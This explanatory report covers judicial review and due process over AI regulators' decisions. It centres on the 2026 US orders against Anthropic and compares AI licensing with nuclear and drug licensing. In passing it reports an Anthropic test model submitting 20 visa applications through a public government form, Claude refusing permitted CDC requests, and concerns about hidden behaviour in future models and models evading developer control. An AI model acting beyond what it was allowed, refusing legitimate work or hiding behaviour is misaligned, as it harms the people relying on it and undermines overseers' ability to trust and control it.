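# Judicial review and due process over AI regulators' decisions

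## What AI regulators can order and how a decision reaches a court

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. A judge reviewing an order to close a bridge asks whether the law let the inspector close it, whether the inspector followed the required steps, and whether the reasons make sense. Governments are now acquiring comparable powers to approve an AI model, restrict who may use it or shut it down. Most of these powers concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which bills often define by the amount of computation used to train them. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's architects.

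American courts can hear a challenge to an AI regulator's decision even without an AI statute. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets default rules for how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Constitution adds due process, which requires notice and a fair chance to be heard when government takes away liberty or property. How much either protects a company depends heavily on the kind of decision the agency has made.

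### Four kinds of decision

A general rule binds every developer in a class. For example, under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers publish. An agency making a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, take public comments, and explain the version it adopts. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this procedure keeps regulated companies from capturing the process and gives them something predictable to plan around.

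A developer is not entitled to its own hearing on a rule that applies to many developers. The Supreme Court established this principle in 1915 in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, after a Denver property owner objected to an across-the-board increase in valuations. The Court reasoned that when a rule affects a great many people, their protection lies in the political process. In *Londoner v. Denver* in 1908, however, it had held that the city owed a hearing to landowners whom it charged individually for paving their street. Decisions about one model or one company generally fall under *Londoner*.

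The clearest case is a decision to approve or refuse a single model, which the regulator bases on one file of test results. If the regulator doesn't decide, the effect depends on how the law is designed. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, should evaluate every frontier model before release. But as Khan reads the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Where the law requires approval, a delay blocks a release just as a refusal does, and the company may have to sue to get an answer. The APA allows such a suit, because a court can compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed.

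A ban or restriction can also apply to a company itself, for example by cutting it off from government contracts or from a class of customers. Because the government starts by singling out a particular company, these measures often raise suspicions that it is punishing that company.

An emergency order suspends or restricts a model immediately because officials believe the danger is imminent, and the company usually gets its hearing afterwards. An order that immediately stops one company from offering one model belongs to several kinds of order at once, and lawyers will argue over which label fits because it affects how much process the company can demand.

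### A refusal, from notice to remedy

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law, and a company called Larkfield asks the Commerce Department to approve a model called Heron. (Both are invented.)

In March the department writes to Larkfield that it intends to refuse, because its testers think Heron gives a novice real help in attacking the software that runs power grids. The letter summarises the tests and gives Larkfield thirty days to answer. Giving a company notice and a chance to respond before an order takes effect is called pre-deprivation process. Larkfield replies that the testers had switched off Heron's safeguards, and it submits its own results. An official who took no part in the testing hears both sides, and in May the department issues a written refusal.

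Larkfield can sue only now, because a US court normally reviews only final agency action, a completed decision with legal consequences, and the March letter was a warning. Larkfield must also have standing, which means that it has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury that the court can remedy. The company can easily show this because it cannot sell its product. Standing would be harder to show for a hospital that had been waiting for Heron, or for a safety group that wanted to challenge an approval.

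A statute can also remove, delay or channel court review, which is called preclusion. The licensing law might require companies to file every challenge in one court in Washington within sixty days. A company that files late or in the wrong court can lose without the court considering the model.

The judges work from the administrative record, the documents the department had when it decided. Any test results that Larkfield left out of its April reply will therefore normally stay out of the case. The court applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, the usual US test of an agency's reasoning, to decide whether the department considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice rationally. Courts also give some weight, called deference, to an agency's view of the law or the facts. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, they defer much less on what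 a statute means, but still a good deal on technical matters such as how to test a model.

Suppose Larkfield wins because the department never answered the point about the safeguards, and the court orders vacatur, which sets the refusal aside and ends its legal effect. Heron still cannot go on sale. Larkfield is an applicant again, and the department may rerun the tests, deal with the objection and refuse a second time. A stay, which is a court's temporary suspension of an order while it decides the case, would not allow Heron to go on sale either, because suspending a refusal does not produce an approval. If Heron had already been on the market when the department banned it, either remedy could have put it back.

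In a merits appeal, by contrast, the court or tribunal may decide the question afresh and replace the regulator's decision with its own, so Larkfield could have won its approval there. Several British regulatory statutes provide for such appeals, but they are unusual for decisions of American federal agencies.

### What governments can do as of December 2026

Larkfield's licensing law does not exist, and no US statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing an AI model. The nearest thing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers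 may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

Section 3(c) of the order bars reading the review scheme as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Section 5(c), which is boilerplate in many executive orders, provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model therefore could not sue under the order. It would need to rely on the APA, another statute or the Constitution, and as long as participation is voluntary, it would struggle to identify a decision with legal consequences.

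Section 3(c) limits only the powers that officials can draw from section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described this as a de facto licensing regime that relied on authorities not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

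The government can also put pressure on AI companies through procurement. A national-security memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs agency heads to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policies, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI* (2026). Because the government is acting as a customer, a company that loses a contract can still sell to everyone else, though this may do little to offset the loss for a firm with a large defence business.

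Much of what the federal government does about frontier AI takes neither form. The vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In that accord, dated 29 September, company leaders agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits. In early December they also accepted deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that signs a nonbinding accord has no order to challenge in court, even if it felt pressured to sign.

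An October demand from the White House is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the task force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Anyone contesting the demand would first have to persuade a judge that it had legal consequences.

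The states have gone further in legislation, but with a different focus. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws makes release depend on a regulator's approval. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from January 2027. According to Mintz, the maximum penalty there is $3 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Unlike in Larkfield's case, it is usually the state that sues over such penalties, and a judge hears the developer's defense before the developer pays anything.

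Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The United Kingdom has no statute specific to frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers.

Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

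- The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July and the Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised without Obernolte formally on board, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost at once, though most of its other measures would wait 18 months.

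None of these bills is law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, a statute might add less new power than it seems to, and could matter more because it turns informal decisions into written ones that a court can examine.

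### What too little review costs, and too much

A regulator with these powers will sometimes be wrong, and with AI it may be hard to tell when. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and that even cyber and biological capabilities lack settled tests. An agency working from such evidence could block a safe product or approve a dangerous one. Courts are more likely to hear a case about the blocked product, because the company behind it has standing and a reason to sue.

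Regulators' decisions can be distorted by favouritism or retaliation as well as by honest error. Khan writes that a body that keeps updating its own standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before ...", which in this industry means one of a handful of large developers. A phrase as loose as "pattern of conduct" also lets an official punish a company for criticising the government and call it contract management. A duty to give reasons on a record makes this riskier for the official but doesn't prevent it, because the official can hide a bad motive behind a respectable reason.

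Litigation takes time, however. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and its list of causes includes a model evading its developer's control. If such an incident is days away, an agency has no useful power if it must finish a hearing first or if courts routinely suspend its orders. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made the related complaint that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Slow courts can also fail the companies they are supposed to protect, because by the time a developer wins a year-long case, competitors may have long since overtaken its model.

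Safety and fairness to the company can support each other. Bullock objects that surprised officials had to improvise the Fable 5 order using laws written for other purposes, an objection that holds even if the danger was real. Improvising is unfair to the company, and it also puts the order at risk, because a judge who doubts its legal authority may suspend it however serious the danger. If Congress spelled out the power, the evidence needed to use it and a quick hearing, the company would be better protected and the order would be more likely to survive in court.

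## The United States government's 2026 orders against Anthropic

The US government restricted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, twice in 2026. In February and March it barred the company from military supply chains and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged those orders in two courts, which reached opposite results. In June an export letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and the department lifted the restriction before any court ruled on it.

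### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

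Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law never addressed, and offered to help the military move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the government, not a private company, decides how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include the lawful-use clause. On 24 February, he told Anthropic that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

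Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media telling all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation in his own post. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

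On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The reasoning came from a four-page memo dated 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box under a hostile party's control. He complained that the company had sought an approval role in operations, had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

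Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the orders, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes required it. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, can review actions taken under section 4713. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation under the APA in a California district court, where it could also challenge the two social media posts. Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available,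 but other differences between them affected the outcome.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
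| Route to court | District court, under the APA | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

The two courts reached different results within a month. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked all the orders in the California case until she could decide it. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

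On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic was therefore excluded from Defense Department contracts but could keep working with other agencies. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

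### Can an uncooperative supplier be a security risk?

Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacking, citing a 2010 Senate report on the danger of counterfeit or malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government replied that a company so hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, and that courts should defer to the Pentagon's predictions. Lin answered that even the greatest deference requires some articulable reason to suspect sabotage, and she found none. She reasoned that if distrust alone were enough, the statute would place no real limit on the secretary.

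The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that this left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model would work as needed.

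Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May argument, she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The wording of the statutes accounts for part of the disagreement. Lin could rely on the word "adversary", which section 4713 does not use in its definition, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". However, both definitions start with sabotage and malicious insertion, so a court could have read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only similarly hostile conduct. Katsas and Rao read it more broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises them for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.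 CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, made a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the decision leaves contractors less certain what counts as a risk.

The majority's wider reading also matters for other developers, which commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Under that reading, those refusals can count towards a finding that the developer threatens national security, even if the restriction isn't secret and the customer knew about it when it signed the contract.

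### The same incidents, read differently

The two courts considered much the same events. Lin examined one case, from 2025, in which Claude had refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. Michael's evidence about the overseas operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

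Anthropic also submitted evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or turn it off. To replace the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael had said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then told Lin that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the real danger was a future version with something hidden in it.

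That narrower argument deserves more weight than the original one. Nobody can yet fully inspect what a large model has learned, and testing can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Anthropic also trains values into Claude, using what it calls a constitution, and some of those values might conflict with a military order. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability, combined with the Pentagon's lack of trust in the vendor, could justify the decision. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, but still agrees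 with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security.

Lin answered that the argument applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers. Trust arguably matters more when nobody can inspect the product, but Lin had reasons to doubt that lost trust drove the decision. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the disputed restrictions already in place. Three days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had suggested declaring the company essential to national security. In April, White House officials were discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

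The paperwork behind the designation was also weak. Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth publicly announced its conclusion. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary responsible for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. Section 3252 requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth wrote in his letters that no such measures were available but did not discuss any. Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious, and concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext.

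Lin considered Michael's "very close" email as further evidence. The email was not in the administrative record, but courts make an exception when a challenger presents signs that the government acted in bad faith. Lin noted that she would have reached the same result without the email.

The statutes explain little of this difference. Both courts had to decide how much evidence is needed to support a prediction about security. The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that there was general doubt about whether Claude would perform, while Judge Lin wanted a reason to think that Anthropic in particular would sabotage Claude.

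### Notice and the chance to answer

Before deciding whether Anthropic had received due process, Lin had to decide whether the government had taken away anything the Constitution protects. Under the "stigma-plus" test, damage to a reputation counts only if the government also removes some legal right or status. Lin held that the orders did both, because they branded Anthropic an adversary and ended its right to compete for federal work.

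She then applied the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for avoiding more procedure. The risk of a mistake was high because the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected it. The government pointed out that the company had thirty days to ask for reconsideration and could go to court. Lin held that a hearing afterwards suffices only when there is real urgency, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it, and that the government had shown none.

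The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due-process claim. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received notice on 4 March but did not see the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

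Section 4713 helped the government because it expressly allows an agency head to act first in an urgent case and give notice as soon as practicable afterwards. But a statute cannot reduce what the Constitution requires, and Lin cited a 2001 D.C. Circuit decision in which officials had complied with their statute and still violated due process. The more important difference was that Lin demanded evidence of urgency, while the D.C. Circuit majority let the Pentagon's judgment stand. The Pentagon had argued with Anthropic for months and then planned to keep using Claude for up to six more, which is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent to wait for a written reply.

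The majority's holding is also in tension with a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued five weeks earlier in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on *Hesai* and saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently.

### Punishment for speech, or a failed negotiation?

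Anthropic argued in both courts that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly, and Lin agreed. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and attacked its ideology, and in his memo, Michael had treated its statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

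The government said it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for about two years and nobody had described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. At the 30 July hearing, which Lawfare covered, she had asked whether the government could terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

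The D.C. Circuit treated the dispute as a failed negotiation, with Katsas writing that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported stricter AI regulation. A customer can ordinarily stop dealing with a supplier that rejects its terms, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The two courts disagreed over whether the designation was a way of ending the relationship or a punishment.

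Part of that difference came from the government actions each court was reviewing. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from private companies. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much easier to explain as a purchasing decision. The statutes do not explain the difference, because the First Amendment protects a company equally under either one.

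### What each ruling changed

The government told Lin that Hegseth's post had no legal effect because he lacked the authority to order a boycott, so nobody should have taken it literally. She held that the post was still a final agency action because the secretary had issued it in definite terms, it demanded immediate compliance, and companies that ignored it risked losing military contracts. She reasoned that if a lack of authority prevented review, courts could never set aside the orders that most clearly exceed an agency's powers.

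Lin decided to set aside both the boycott and the section 3252 designation. The government wanted her to return the designation to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the designation's problems went beyond procedure and five months under the preliminary injunction had produced no evidence of harm. She also approved a permanent injunction because vacating the Pentagon's decisions would not stop other agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

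Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed one claim against five agencies that she found had taken no final action. Her decision does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from ending a contract lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's petitions, which left the section 4713 designation in force. Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders, but one surviving designation was enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts. The California ruling protected Anthropic's work with other agencies and its ordinary trade with companies that also supply the military.

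On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc (before all its active judges). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling.

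Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the conflict with *Hesai* gives the judges a more specific reason to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November.

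### The export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's export-control letter barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. It arrived on 12 June, while the D.C. Circuit was considering its decision, and Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes' notice. A company cannot check every user's nationality in that time, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, so Americans lost access too. The department later granted partial relief and lifted the restriction on 30 June.

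Export law allows the department to act this fast because the regulations let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without making a rule or holding a hearing. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from review under the APA. To challenge the orders in court, Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution, or on an argument that export law does not cover access to a model.

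A serious argument for very short notice is that if a model gives foreign users a dangerous capability, a week's warning lets them use it for another week. This argument is stronger for a model already available to the public than for the Pentagon's dispute, in which the supposed danger came from a supplier whose product the military planned to keep using for months.

But the notice was too short for Anthropic to correct a factual mistake before it had to act, and the Pentagon's memo shows that an official can misunderstand the technology in ways one informed reply would correct. Even a few hours might have been enough for the company to propose a narrower measure than a worldwide withdrawal, such as limiting access to customers whose nationality it could confirm. Whether that would have been safe depends on what the government feared and how quickly a user could have done harm.

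The D.C. Circuit's later reasoning would not have fitted this order well. Katsas and Rao treated the Pentagon as a customer that had refused to buy on a supplier's terms, but the Commerce Department was acting as a regulator, and its letter affected sales to people who had no dealings with the government. Lin's approach to due process would have helped Anthropic more, because she required officials to show why they could not wait. By the time she ruled in August, the department had lifted the restriction, and no court had decided whether 90 minutes was enough.

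## Hearings before approval in nuclear, drug and AI licensing

Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice of the June export order. By contrast, some licensing systems keep a product from the public until the government approves it, and disputes over approval can last years. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and nuclear-waste sites, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Both agencies offer a refused applicant a hearing. A reactor's neighbour may also be able to force a hearing, but a patient who thinks a new drug is unsafe can only petition the FDA and perhaps sue later.

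### How an outsider gets a nuclear hearing

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to grant a hearing, on request, to "any person whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding, and to admit that person as a party. Lawyers call this a contested hearing. For some licences, including permits to build a power reactor, the NRC must also hold a "mandatory" hearing even if nobody objects.

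An outsider who wants a contested hearing usually has 60 days from the public notice to file a petition. The petition must show standing, which for a new power reactor generally means living within about 50 miles. Under the NRC's intervention rule, 10 C.F.R. 2.309, it must also contain at least one admissible contention. To be admissible, a contention must state a specific issue and its basis, stay within the scope of the proceeding, and show that the issue matters to a finding the NRC must make. It must also cite supporting facts or expert opinion and identify a genuine dispute with the application.

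A petition arguing that reactors are dangerous will therefore fail, while one arguing that the applicant's flood calculation omits an upstream dam, supported by a hydrologist's statement, has a chance. Petitioners generally cannot challenge NRC regulations in an individual case. The NRC tightened the contention test in 1989, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the stricter test in 1990 in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*.

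An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, normally one lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit each contention. If it admits one, it takes evidence, mostly in writing, and the applicant has to prove its case on that issue. The loser can ask the commissioners to review the decision and then go to a federal appeals court. A petitioner whom the board turns away can also appeal.

The number of contentions that survive varies widely. When Interim Storage Partners applied to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas, the board admitted one contention, about wildlife studies the company had cited but not made available. The board dismissed it once the company produced the studies. A board considering Holtec's similar project in New Mexico admitted none in 2019.

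Entergy applied in 2007 to renew the licences of Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City. The state of New York and two environmental groups persuaded a board to admit more than a dozen contentions, and the NRC did not renew the licences until 2018, after Entergy had settled with its main opponents by agreeing to close the plant early. The reactors ran throughout, because the APA keeps an existing licence in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. That protection does not cover a new reactor, which has no existing licence, and it would not cover a new AI model for the same reason.

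### *NRC v. Texas*

The west Texas project also produced the leading case on who can challenge a nuclear licence in court. The NRC granted the licence in 2021. Texas had submitted comments but never tried to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner, had tried, but the NRC refused to admit it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. Texas and Fasken challenged the licence itself in the Fifth Circuit, which vacated it in 2023.

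In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. The Hobbs Act, which governs court review of NRC licences, allows only an aggrieved "party" to sue. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the applicant or a successful intervenor is a party, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* explains. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that would-be intervenors can still go to court, either to challenge the NRC's refusal to admit them or, if admitted, to challenge the final licence.

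The first route is narrow, because a court reviewing a refusal to intervene considers whether the petitioner offered an admissible contention and may never decide whether the licence is lawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that Texas and Fasken had participated enough to count as parties. The majority did not rule on the challengers' main complaint, that the NRC lacked the power to license the site.

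The choice between "party" and a broader phrase such as "person adversely affected" in an AI licensing law could therefore determine whether a safety group or a state can challenge an approval. If Congress chose "party", a group that only sent in comments could have lost its chance to sue by the time the regulator made a decision.

### The drive to shorten nuclear hearings

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and at most a year to decide whether an existing one may keep operating. Contested cases have historically taken much longer, according to the NRC's *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* (2026).

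The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), aims to finish most contested cases in 8 to 14 months. Most of the time saved would come from taking evidence earlier. At present, a board generally waits until the NRC's staff finish their technical review. Under the proposal, it would start as soon as practicable after admitting a contention, while the review continued. The schedule allows a second round of contentions if new information emerges. After a cut-off date, a new contention would also have to meet the stricter test for reopening the record.

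The parties would have to do more work at the start. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) notes that petitioners would need to name the legal requirement at issue and applicants would have to answer on the merits, with evidence and expert declarations. Currently they can limit their first arguments to whether a contention is admissible. The change would shorten a case, but a community group would have to pay its experts before it knew whether the board would hear them.

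A board's decision would still take effect immediately by default, even if someone appealed. The NRC could therefore issue the licence by the deadline and let the appeal continue afterwards.

The NRC has already changed the mandatory hearing. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) notes that the Atomic Energy Act requires the hearing but prescribes neither its format nor its purpose. Commissioners used to hold it at the end of a case, as a check on the staff's work. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026), the hearing now takes place 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review, before the staff has written its safety review, and a staff facilitator can run it. The campaign group objects that the new hearing produces no findings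 and binds nobody. If so, it gives the public an early chance to speak but no longer tests the staff's conclusions. Congress could prevent this in an AI statute by specifying what the hearing must decide.

### Drug approval

A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and effective. The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about a year, including a two-month filing period, and a priority application in about eight months. If the agency is not satisfied, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems. Most companies that still want approval fix the problems and apply again rather than request a formal hearing, because hearings are slow and the FDA seldom holds one.

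A company that insists on a hearing asks the FDA for a formal notice of opportunity for one. The FDA has 60 days to approve the drug or issue the notice, and the company then has 30 days to request the hearing. By statute, the hearing should start within 90 days after that, and the FDA should rule within 90 days of the deadline for final briefs. Those limits add up to nine months, not counting the hearing and the briefing. The company can then challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court, which must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

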